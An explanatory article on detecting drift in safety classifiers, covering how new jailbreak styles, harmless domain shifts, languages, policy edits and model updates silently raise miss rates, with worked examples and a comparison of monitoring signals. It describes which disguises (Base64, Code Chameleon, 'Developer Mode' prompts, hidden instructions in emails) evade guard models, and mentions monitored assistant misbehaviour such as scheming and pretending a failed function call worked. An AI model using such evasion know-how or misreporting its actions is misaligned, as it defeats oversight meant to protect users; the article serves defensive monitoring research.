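# Detecting drift in harmful requests before a safety classifier degrades unnoticed

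## Guard models, drift and the missing error signal

Drift detection means monitoring a stream of data for changes in its statistical properties. Engineers use it on factory sensors, card payments and network traffic, and operators of AI services can use it on guard models, also called safety classifiers. A guard model estimates whether the requests sent to a language model, or the model's replies, are harmful. Its developers train it on past examples, but people keep inventing ways to ask for harmful things and ordinary users bring new subjects, so the text it receives can come to differ from its training data. The share of harmful requests it lets through may then rise for weeks while all the operator's metrics look normal.

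### Scores, cut-offs and two kinds of error

The guard model gives each text a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful. The operator chooses a cut-off, and the system flags every text that scores above it. Some services then refuse to answer, some send the text to a human reviewer, and some hand the request to a weaker model. The AI company Anthropic took the last approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Anthropic said at the launch that an older model answers when the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor).

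A guard model's miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful requests that it fails to flag. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the cut-off for flagging reduces misses but adds false positives. A miss rate therefore means little on its own, since a cut-off of zero would flag practically every request and make the service useless. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) compares jailbreak detectors by their miss rates at one fixed false positive rate, such as 1%. Jailbreaks are prompts whose wording gets a language model to answer harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse.

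How an operator balances false positives against missed misuse depends on how much harm a miss could do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a launch with almost all biology queries blocked. The company accepted the many false positives it expected because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. Two months later, it rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it. In testing, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

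How well these classifiers work now affects when frontier models are released. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of Fable 5's class, only to selected organisations, and said that general release of models with such abilities would have to wait for safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. By June it judged the safeguards robust enough. The classifiers run on every user request, according to Anthropic's help page. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because it had found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), which quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Decisions like these depend on tests run at a particular date, and the miss rate in those tests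 applies only to the attacks they included.

### What can change

Write *x* for the text of a request and *y* for its correct label, 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Three quantities then describe the traffic:

- *p(x)*, how often each kind of text arrives;
- *p(y)*, the share of requests that are harmful and the share that are not;
- *p(y|x)*, the probability of each label for a given text, which is to say the rule that connects texts to labels.

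Drift is a change over time in any of them. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define drift between time *t* and time *t + w* as a change in the joint distribution of texts and labels, *P*ₜ(*X*, *y*) ≠ *P*ₜ₊𝓌(*X*, *y*). Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, give an equivalent condition, that a stream has no drift exactly when the data and their time of arrival are statistically independent. The texts are not drifting if nobody could use a request's text to guess when it arrived with better than chance accuracy.

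A change in *p(x)* is input drift. It may come from a new jailbreak style, meaning a family of prompts that use similar wording or framing to obtain harmful answers. It may also come from new subjects, languages or kinds of user, in which case it is usually called domain shift. For example, a service that opens in Indonesia and starts receiving a tenth of its requests in Indonesian has undergone domain shift, even if none of the new requests are harmful.

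The share of harmful requests, *p(y)*, can change without any new kinds of request appearing. Suppose a hacking forum recommends the service and twice as many people send familiar attacks. The guard model's miss rate stays the same, but twice as many harmful requests get through.

The definition of harmful can also change, which changes the correct label for the same text. Anthropic's rewrite of its biology rules is close to a public example. The launch version often diverted questions about lab results or symptoms, and an update in August allowed most of them. This is a change in *p(y|x)* if *y* means "the rules require blocking this". If *y* means "harmful", the correct label stayed the same, since Anthropic called the earlier diversions false positives. An operator has to choose between these meanings before measuring either error rate.

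Researchers call a change in *p(y|x)* "real" drift and a change in *p(x)* "virtual" drift. The names are misleading here, because virtual drift alone is enough to degrade a guard model.

The three quantities are linked because the share of harmful requests is a sum over all texts, *p(y=1)* = Σₓ *p(x)* *p(y=1|x)*. If the labels stay fixed, that share can change only when the mix of texts changes. Piet and colleagues assume that *p(x)* and *p(y)* may shift but the label of any given prompt does not. This seems reasonable over a period of months, since a request for bomb-making instructions remains harmful however the sender disguises it. Yet under that assumption, a detector they trained once and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% after nine months.

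The arithmetic behind such a decline is simple. A miss rate is an average over whatever harmful requests happen to arrive:

*m* = Σₖ *w*ₖ *m*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the share of harmful requests that use style *k*, and *m*ₖ is the guard model's miss rate on that style. Training tends to make *m*ₖ small for styles in the training data but gives little assurance about other styles. Even if the guard model's parameters and every *m*ₖ stay fixed after release, the average *m* rises if attackers move from styles with a low *m*ₖ to styles with a high one. The false positive rate likewise rises when harmless users take up subjects that resemble dangerous ones.

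Drift can also leave a classifier unharmed. If users who used to ask for recipes start asking for travel plans, *p(x)* changes a great deal, but both error rates may stay the same. Hinder and colleagues describe the connection between a model's losses and real drift as "rather vague", since it depends on the type of model and the setting. An alarm from a drift detector is therefore a reason to check the guard model's errors, which has to be done separately.

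### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Changes also differ in how they unfold, which affects how much evidence a detector has to work with on any one day.

In sudden drift, the distribution changes at a single moment. A guard model would face this if another company connected its app to the service overnight and sent all its customers' requests through. The August change to Anthropic's biology rules was also sudden, but it changed how requests are labeled.

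Gradual drift has a period of overlap, in which requests come from both the old distribution and the new one and the new one slowly gains ground:

*p*ₜ(*x*) = (1 − λₜ) *p*_old(*x*) + λₜ *p*_new(*x*)

The mixing rate λₜ is the share of the stream that comes from the new kind of request. New jailbreak styles tend to arrive through this kind of mixing. Piet and colleagues describe them as spreading by diffusion, in which somebody finds a prompt that works and shares it on a social platform, and others then adopt it at scale. To simulate this, they used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreak prompts, and sampled each day's attacks with probabilities proportional to the votes at the time. A warning is most useful to a defender at the beginning, but λₜ is then close to zero, so the stream contains very few of the new requests to detect.

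Researchers often treat incremental drift as a separate type, in which the distribution itself passes through intermediate forms without a clear line between old and new. Attackers who change a few words of a known template each week would produce this kind of drift.

In recurring drift, traffic returns to a distribution that the service has seen before. For instance, students might ask more questions about toxins and infectious diseases before exams each term, and fewer during the holidays. Nothing is wrong, but a detector that compares today's traffic with a sample from July may raise an alarm every time. Whether a detector flags a seasonal pattern depends on the choice of reference data, the sample used to represent normal traffic.

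### Why the decline is silent

Many systems' predictions can later be checked against what happened. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and a bank hears from its customers about payments they never made. Many drift detectors rely on this kind of feedback. Khan and Sadaoui call these methods learner-based. They track the classifier's error rate and raise an alarm when it climbs, so they need the true label of each item, or at least of a steady sample.

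A guard model has no comparable supply of labels. Piet and colleagues assume that the defender does not know the true label of any prompt. In practice, defenders know slightly more, because staff can review the flagged requests and work out how many flags were mistaken. But staff usually do not read the unflagged requests, which make up nearly all of the traffic. A harmful request that the guard model misses is among these, with a low score like that of a harmless request. The person who sent it has no reason to complain, because they got an answer.

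People complain about false positives. Anthropic tells users whenever a weaker model has taken over, and it expected some of them to find this frustrating. An operator who relies on user feedback will therefore hear a lot about false positives and almost nothing about misses, and may be tempted to loosen the cut-off when misses are already rising.

A second detection method can reveal harmful requests that a classifier misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes one such method at Anthropic. After each reply, a short instruction prompts the Claude model to assess the safety of the conversation it has just had. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not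 identified. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both miss.

Missing flags can go unnoticed for months, as an episode unrelated to drift shows. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), a news article on the company's own disclosures, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later ran another model over every human message from the period, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with permission. The harm was apparently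 small, but flags from those platforms had stopped completely for eleven months, and a miss rate that rises by a few percentage points is much harder to notice.

Looking back also requires stored traffic. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of Fable 5's class for 30 days, partly to defend against new jailbreaks, and then deletes it in almost all cases. If a decline goes unnoticed for three months, most of the requests from when it began are gone.

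### An illustrative service

In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its guard model misses 2% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it flags 1,979 requests, of which 980 are harmful and 999 are harmless, and it misses 20 harmful requests.

A new jailbreak style then replaces 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and nothing else changes. The guard model misses 80% of the new style, which is 40 requests, and 19 of the remaining 950.

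| Illustrative service, per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests in the new style | 0 | 50 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 980 | 941 |
| Misses | 20 | 59 |
| Miss rate | 2% | 5.9% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 999 | 999 |
| All flags | 1,979 | 1,940 |

Misses have nearly tripled, but the operator can see only that daily flags have fallen by 39. If flags occur independently, their daily number roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of about 44, the square root of the mean. The fall is smaller than one standard deviation, and a count of 1,940 or lower would occur by chance on about one day in five even if nothing had changed. Real counts vary more than this because of weekends, holidays and outages.

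Reading unflagged requests at random would be a slow way to find misses. After the change, 59 of the 998,060 unflagged requests are misses, about one in 17,000. A reviewer who labelled 1,000 of them every day would find a miss once in 17 days on average, compared with once in 50 days before the change. The mixing rate of the new style across the whole stream is 50 in a million, or 0.005%.

Even an operator who noticed the drop in flags could not tell what caused it. If 40 senders of old-style attacks had given up, flags would also have dropped by about 39, and the service would have become slightly safer. If the 50 new attacks had been added to the old 1,000 instead of replacing some of them, flags would have risen by 10, to 1,989, and misses would have risen to 60.

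## How guard models lose accuracy as requests change

Researchers need dated attacks to measure how fast a guard model loses accuracy, and most jailbreak datasets have no dates. Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset for this reason, and it offers the most direct evidence on speed. Other tests measure how far accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs, but not how soon that will happen in a live service.

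### Nine months of dated jailbreaks

JailbreaksOverTime contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from Discord, Reddit and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers confirmed them by hand. They generated the other 3,000 by simulating what attackers might have sent each day.

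The simulation draws on 188 archived snapshots of JailbreakChat, which yielded 76 usable exploits. An exploit is a piece of wording that can carry any harmful question. For each day, the researchers drew ten exploits at random and attached a harmful question to each. Every draw had an even chance of imitating a novice or an experienced user. Novices use whatever is well known, so their probability of choosing exploit *i* is proportional to its net votes *v*ᵢ (upvotes minus downvotes). Experienced users follow trends, so theirs is proportional to how fast the votes are rising:

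- novice: *P*(*i*) ∝ max(*v*ᵢ, 0)
- experienced user: *P*(*i*) ∝ max(d*v*ᵢ/d*t*, 0)

Piet and colleagues trained a fixed detector, a small language model (Llama-3.2-3B), on the first month of this data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, or about 0.6 percentage points a month. A looser cut-off, with a false positive rate of 1%, reduced the decline, and the detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month. In the illustrative service, this would raise the number of harmless requests flagged each day from 999 to 9,990.

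These miss rates are based on few prompts. The dataset has roughly 390 jailbreaks a month, so 5.5% is about 21 misses, and one or two popular exploits could account for all of them. The timing is also partly artificial, because the researchers treated the day on which an exploit had the most net votes as its first day and dropped all earlier votes. The data therefore omits each exploit's slow early spread, when a warning would help most. Jailbreaks also make up a sixth of the data, compared with one in a thousand requests in the illustrative service. This doesn't affect the miss rate, but it would make a new style far easier to spot.

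The simulated attackers do not react to the detector, and they use methods from 2023, mostly single messages written by hand, such as a popular prompt that asked ChatGPT to act as if it had a "Developer Mode". Such prompts changed slowly enough that a detector retrained every week on its own labels missed only 0.3% of them. Among prompts that drew harmful answers, the same training method caught only 14% of those made by GCG and 10% of those made by AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were absent from the data. The slow decline in JailbreaksOverTime therefore describes variations on known attacks, and a new attack method can defeat a detector on the day it appears.

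Malware research offers a useful comparison because it has dated records of real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware classifier trained on the first three months of a 14-month record and tested on each later month. Its ROC-AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, never fell below 0.9986, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Despite this near-perfect score, the rates of false alarms and missed malware both changed. The cut-off was meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but in two of the months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total, and the classifier caught 70–96% of it, compared with 97–99% of malware from known families.

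### Unfamiliar attacks

The simplest way to isolate the effect of a new style is to keep the harmful question the same and change only how it is presented. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports such a test on LlamaGuard-8B, a guard model from Meta. The model blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts. It blocked 50% of the same prompts when they were placed in a jailbreak template called SmartGPT, 20% when they were disguised with a code-based method called Code Chameleon, and 12% when they were encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. The illustrative service's 80% miss rate on a new style is therefore within the measured range, although LlamaGuard-8B started with a miss rate of 28% rather than 2%.

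Accuracy on published test prompts may overstate how well guard models do, since developers can train on those prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, but its accuracy on the public prompts was just 56.2%.

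Some of these gaps exaggerate how much worse the guard models are at catching new harmful prompts. Young's accuracy figures include harmless prompts, which make up more than a third of the public set but only 10 of the 145 new prompts. A model that lets nearly everything through therefore loses accuracy on the new set even if it is no worse at catching harm. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, yet Young's totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard-8B did get much worse, catching about 90% of harmful prompts in the public set but only about a third in the new one. Some of the new prompts' labels are also debatable. In one prompt, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database, which an honest person might also ask.

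Outsiders can rarely tell what data a commercial guard model was trained on. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own guard models on a dataset that excluded seven kinds of failure. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but only 31.3% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over the seven kinds. The paper gives a higher average, 38.8%, because it counts the familiar conversations as an eighth kind. The result for jailbreaks, 46.3%, is the most relevant to a guard model that screens requests, because the other six kinds are misbehaviour by the assistant, such as pretending that a failed function call had worked.

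Feng and colleagues tested whether more varied training data prevents this loss of accuracy. They first trained seven guard models, each with one of the held-out kinds of failure added to its training data. For each kind, they counted the conversations caught by at least one of the six models trained on the other kinds, then trained a single model on those six kinds together. If variety improves generalisation, the single model should catch more than the six separate models combined. It caught clearly more for some failures, such as scheming, but the results were similar for most. Larger guard models did better throughout, but an ensemble of five did slightly worse than one model because its members' scores were highly correlated. Commercial developers train on many more kinds of failure, so their guard models may lose less accuracy, but these results give little reason to expect variety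 alone to prevent the loss.

Guard models can catch some unfamiliar attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a language model will read. Biswas set each detector's cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts and kept it fixed. The detectors missed only 1–14% of a separate set of jailbreaks, which resembled what they had been built to catch. They missed 69–97% of instructions that were hidden in emails and tables and changed the language model's task without containing anything harmful. One detector scored an instruction 0.600 when meaningless padding surrounded it, but 0.007 when it was inside a coherent document of the same length.

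Biswas emphasises that the missed attacks had scores very close to zero, which would normally indicate near-certainty that a text is safe. This is partly because the cut-offs lay between 0.004 and 0.028, so every miss had to score below 0.028. The detectors were also weak before any shift, missing 53–84% of the attacks in the dataset used to set the cut-offs. Even so, an operator who reviews only texts that score around 0.4 or 0.5 will never see these attacks, because they score like ordinary harmless requests.

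Biswas also prompted a general language model to act as a detector. It usually scored the hidden instructions higher than harmless documents, with a ROC-AUC of 0.909, but it missed 80.5% of the instructions because the cut-off, chosen on other data, was too high.

### Cut-offs that no longer fit harmless traffic

The same problem arises when harmless requests change. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in the internal signals of the language model they protect. They set each detector's cut-off to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. The main detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on which of four language models it was protecting. Each cut-off was based on only 200 Dolly prompts, but random error from a sample that size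 would rarely push the share flagged above 9%.

An operator can reduce these false positives by recalibrating the cut-off on real traffic. In the experiment, that brought MTK's false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the higher cut-off also let more attacks through. On Llama-2, average detection across twelve jailbreak styles dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. A change in harmless traffic can therefore lead an operator to raise the cut-off to stop complaints, which makes the classifier miss more attacks even if attackers have changed nothing.

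Results differ widely between attack styles, which the average does not show. One style, SAA, adds a specially optimised suffix to the prompt. On Llama-3, MTK had a ROC-AUC of 0.918 for SAA but detected only 0.2% of it. On Llama-2, it detected 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%, so most must have scored just below the cut-off at the lower rate. When scores cluster like this, a slight change in traffic can move a whole style below the cut-off and sharply raise the miss rate.

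*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that new harmless subjects can make a classifier less accurate. Fomin trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. When the test data came from the same datasets as the training data, ROC-AUC exceeded 0.99. Leaving each dataset out of training in turn and testing on it lowered ROC-AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. On harmless emails from the energy company Enron, one classifier's false positive rate was 0.8% when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had seen none. On another unseen harmless dataset, its rate was only 0.4%.

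Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier could do well by recognising where a text came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, which shows that the texts contained clues to their source. Seven standard methods for improving generalisation failed to close the gap.

Drift in harmless requests is easier to see than a new attack. If 10,000 of the illustrative service's daily harmless requests move to a new subject and the guard model flags 10% of them, daily flags rise from 1,979 to 2,969. That is an increase of more than 22 standard deviations under the earlier Poisson assumption, whereas the new jailbreak style lowered flags by less than one standard deviation. An operator will notice the increase within a day, but may mistake it for a wave of attacks until somebody reads the flagged requests.

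### New languages and new rules

Guard models' stated language coverage is a poor guide to how well they perform. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that two recent guard models have a stated coverage of 17 and 119 languages, but that their multilingual training data relies substantially on machine-translated English. Independent tests have found weaker results, including on text that mixes languages. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), the guard model Qwen Guard's labels matched human labels on all 50 Korean examples, but on 86% in Bengali and 70% in Swahili. These rates are rough because there were only 50 examples per language, and they don't show whether the errors were misses or false positives.

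Feng and colleagues' guard model flagged none of 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. This result doesn't show whether the model could detect harm in Swahili, because the test included no harmful conversations in the language and a model that understood no Swahili might also flag nothing. The researchers also added a second score for how far a conversation lay from the training data. This raised average detection over the seven unfamiliar failures from 31.3% to 38.1%, but the combined system flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations. After they added 20 Swahili examples to the data that defined normal, it flagged 7.6% of them.

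Changed rules cause errors even if traffic stays the same. Some guard models read a written policy along with each request, but editing the policy does not reliably change their verdicts. *LPG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed only the rule that an unsafe example had violated, which made the correct answer "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for this task, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. The unchanged verdicts are false positives under the new policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in image guardrails, which often recognise risky content but do not consistently revise a decision when a different policy applies.

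### Changes in the underlying model

A guard model can also lose accuracy when neither the requests nor the rules have changed. Some safety classifiers work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. These classifiers take little compute to run, but each is tied to one version of the language model. If the operator updates that model, the same text may produce different numbers, making the classifier less accurate.

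Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such a change. They trained a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, then added random noise to the embeddings of 2,000 test comments without retraining the classifier. ROC-AUC fell from 85% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The classifier's mean confidence, the probability it gave to the label it chose, fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. It made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. Noise with a standard deviation below 0.01 had little effect, but anything above 0.02 left the classifier close to guessing.

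Sahoo and colleagues simulated a much larger change than their paper suggests. They equate noise of 0.02 with turning the embedding by about 1°, but their formula for random noise adds it separately to each of 896 dimensions. The combined noise therefore has a length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6 and turns the embedding, which has a length of 1, by about 30°. The researchers tested no real model update, and they list the size of the shifts that real updates cause as an open question. Their experiment shows that a classifier can fail while remaining confident, but not how often updates cause this.

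They also conclude that monitoring average confidence will not reliably reveal such a failure. That is true if an operator only checks whether confidence looks high, but comparing it with confidence on earlier traffic would have revealed this failure immediately. Confidence in a choice between two labels lies between 0.5 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.25, and the mean over 2,000 comments has a standard error of at most 0.006. The drop of 0.12 is more than twenty times that. The signal is strong because an update affects every request at once, whereas the new jailbreak style in the illustrative service accounts for 0.005% of requests.

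Some guardrails depend on the model they protect, so replacing that model can make them less effective. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, reports that GradSafe and GradientCuff became less effective when the researchers replaced Llama-3 with Vicuna-13b, an older open model that is easier to jailbreak. GuardReasoner, which works largely independently of the protected model, remained effective.

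### Causes, errors and speed

Of the causes below, only new jailbreak styles have a guard-model measurement with known dates. The speeds given for the other causes are inferred from how each change happens or taken from malware detection.

| Cause | Error it raises | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| New jailbreak style | Misses | Gradual for variations on known methods: from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months in the test by Piet and colleagues. Possibly immediate for a new method |
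| New harmless domain | False positives; also misses if the operator then raises the cut-off | Unmeasured for guard models. A malware classifier's false positive rate reached up to six times its target in some months |
| New language | Probably misses; evidence on false positives is thin | Unmeasured; sudden if the service opens in a new country |
| Changed policy | False positives when a rule is dropped, misses when one is added | Immediate |
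| Changed upstream model | Both, if the classifier relies on the model's internal signals | Immediate, at the update |

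## Choosing the signals to watch

Operators cannot observe the miss rate directly, so they monitor other quantities that may change with it. The table lists ten candidates, none of which responds promptly to every cause of error.

| Signal | Changes that move it | Changes that leave it still | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Harmless users take up subjects the guard model flags; familiar attacks become more or less common | New attacks get through without replacing old ones | Almost nothing |
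| Score distribution | Many requests score differently, as after an upstream update | A few missed attacks score like harmless requests | Storing the scores |
| Share of scores near the cut-off | More requests look ambiguous to the guard model | The guard model makes confident errors | Storing the scores |
| Text embeddings | Subjects, languages or wording change, harmful or not | The rules change; the new requests are very rare | Computing a vector for each request; many alarms for harmless changes |
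| Disagreement with a second classifier | One classifier fails where the other does not | Both fail on the same texts | Running a second model |
| Counts by harm category or language | The change falls mostly within one group | The change spreads thinly across groups | Sorting the traffic; more chances of a false alarm |
| Harmful replies that got through | Attacks pass the guard model and obtain a harmful answer | The language model refuses, or the reply is also in disguise | Screening replies, after the harm has occurred |
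| User reports | False positives annoy people | Attackers get what they want | Staff time |
| Delayed human labels | Either error rate changes enough to show in the sample | Errors are too rare for the sample | Staff time, and days or weeks of delay |
| Replay of known attacks | The guard model, its cut-off or an upstream model changes | Only the traffic changes | A little computation |

Flags and scores take little extra work to collect because the guard model already produces them. The flag rate is a good guide to false positives, which raise it directly, but a poor guide to misses. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that harmful requests a classifier misses count as passed traffic and leave the number of blocked requests unchanged. In the illustrative service, flags fell by 39 only because the new attacks replaced old ones.

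The full distribution of scores contains more information, but a rare attack barely changes it. The 50 new attacks in the illustrative service can change the share of requests below any score by at most 0.00005. Two days of unchanged traffic would typically differ by about 0.001 by chance, more than twenty times as much.

Dividing the traffic into groups can make the same change visible. Suppose all 50 attacks belong to one harm category that normally produces 100 flags a day. Flags in that category would fall to 61, a drop of almost four standard deviations. This only works if the operator was already counting that category, and every extra count can cause more false alarms. If the guard model itself assigns the categories, the requests it misses may have no category. Counts by language avoid this problem because a separate language detector can sort all the traffic.

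Embeddings can reveal a change that doesn't affect the scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gives this as a reason to monitor both. But embeddings also shift with every harmless new subject. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that statistical tests on inputs or outputs can be too sensitive because they ignore the model's performance.

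Replay means running the same known attacks through the guard model every day. Since the texts never change, a change in their scores must come from the system. If the system normally gives a text the same score each time, even one different verdict is worth investigating. Replay would quickly expose the kind of failure that Sahoo and colleagues simulated. It would also have exposed the setting that switched off Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers on its feedback platforms, if the test attacks had gone through those platforms. But replay cannot detect changes in the traffic. A guard model can keep catching every attack in last year's collection while missing a growing share of the attacks in live traffic.

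### Two worlds with identical traffic

Suppose a safety classifier starts receiving 5,000 requests a day in an unfamiliar storytelling style and scores them all near zero. They could be harmless requests from a new writing forum, or the style could be a jailbreak and all 5,000 could be harmful. The texts and scores would be the same in either case.

A drift detector that uses only texts and scores receives the same input in both worlds, so it must raise an alarm in both or in neither (or, if it uses random numbers, with the same probability in both). An alarm would be false in the first world, and a missing alarm would leave 5,000 misses a day undetected in the second. Collecting more traffic doesn't help, because the additional texts are also identical.

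Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general form of this. Nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new texts without assumptions that fix *p(y|x)*, the rule connecting texts to labels, even with perfect knowledge of the labeled past data and the new texts. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, apply the same argument to classifiers that may return several plausible labels, such as "harmful or harmless", when they are unsure. Without labels for the new texts, a classifier of this kind that is reliable in both worlds has to return more labels than necessary in one of them.

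Even if the correct label of a given text never changes, as Piet and colleagues assumed, a classifier's accuracy on new texts can't always be determined without labeling them. Two possible labelings can agree on every text that anyone has labeled and differ only on the new ones. Garg and colleagues note that fixed labels make accuracy identifiable only when the new texts fall within the range of the old ones, and a new jailbreak style may fall outside it. Hinder and colleagues write that without labels, the only drift to consider is virtual drift, meaning changes in the texts themselves.

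However, the two worlds need not be equally likely, because harmful requests usually contain something a competent reader can recognise. If a reviewer reads ten of the stories and finds a request for bomb-making instructions in every one, the harmless world is no longer credible.

A second classifier can do some of this reading. It gives each text the same score in both worlds, so it does not refute the argument, but its past performance is evidence about which world is real. Suppose it flagged 0.1% of harmless requests in earlier tests and now flags 4,000 of the 5,000 stories. If the stories were harmless, we would expect it to flag about five. This comparison assumes that the second classifier's past error rates still roughly apply to the new style, which is a much weaker assumption than that the guard model's do.

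An operator can collect these second opinions without affecting users. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber's guardrail for customer-facing AI agents runs in a "shadow mode" after deployment, observing production traffic without enforcing its decisions. A second classifier could run the same way.

In the illustrative service, suppose the second classifier has the same false positive rate as the guard model, makes its errors independently and catches 80% of the harmful requests that the guard model misses. Before the change, it flags about 1,014 requests a day that the guard model passed, 998 harmless and 16 harmful. After the change, it flags about 1,045, of which 47 are harmful. The total rises by only one standard deviation, so the number of disagreements is a weak signal of the change.

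Reading the requests on which the two classifiers disagree is much more effective than reading unflagged requests at random. About one disagreement in 22 is now a miss, compared with one in 17,000 random unflagged requests. Reviewers who read every disagreement would see daily misses rise from 16 to 47, an increase of almost eight standard deviations. But if the second classifier also missed every request in the new style, they would find about 15 misses a day and see no sign of the change.

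The detectors that Biswas tested came from two vendors, but all of them, and the general language model, did worst on the same harmlessly worded hidden instructions. A different vendor or architecture therefore does not guarantee different weaknesses, so an operator should measure how often two classifiers miss the same attacks. In Leong's tests against an automated attack, a second classifier flagged about three quarters of the inputs that had fooled the first.

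Replies are also worth screening because they may state harmful content plainly even when a jailbreak disguises the request. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that under jailbreak attacks, guard models' confidence was generally more reliable for replies than for prompts. Screening replies also separates attacks that worked from attacks that failed. When Biswas ran the hidden instructions on two open language models, only about two in five worked, and the ones the detectors had missed worked about as often as the ones they had caught. Counting harmful replies therefore gives a lower number than counting missed requests, but it measures the harm done more closely.

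### Margin density

Some detectors monitor only the requests that the classifier labels with low confidence. The best-known example is Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), which Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) introduced in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*. Earlier methods tracked the whole distribution of a classifier's confidence, but MD3 tracks only the share of items in the classifier's margin, the low-confidence region around its decision boundary. If the classifier outputs probabilities, an item is in the margin when the probabilities of the two labels differ by no more than a chosen amount. For example, if that amount is 0.5, the margin contains scores from 0.25 to 0.75.

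MD3 updates a running average after each item:

*MD*ₜ = λ *MD*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) *S*ₜ

Here *S*ₜ is 1 if item *t* lies in the margin and 0 otherwise. The constant λ = (*N* − 1)/*N* makes the average reflect roughly the last *N* items. MD3 signals possible drift when *MD*ₜ differs from its reference value by more than a set number of standard deviations (two in the experiments). People then label the next batch of items, and the classifier is retrained only if its accuracy has fallen significantly.

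The method checks for both increases and decreases in margin density, because drift can move inputs out of the margin as well as into it. In one synthetic test, margin density fell by 0.72 while the error rate rose by 0.41.

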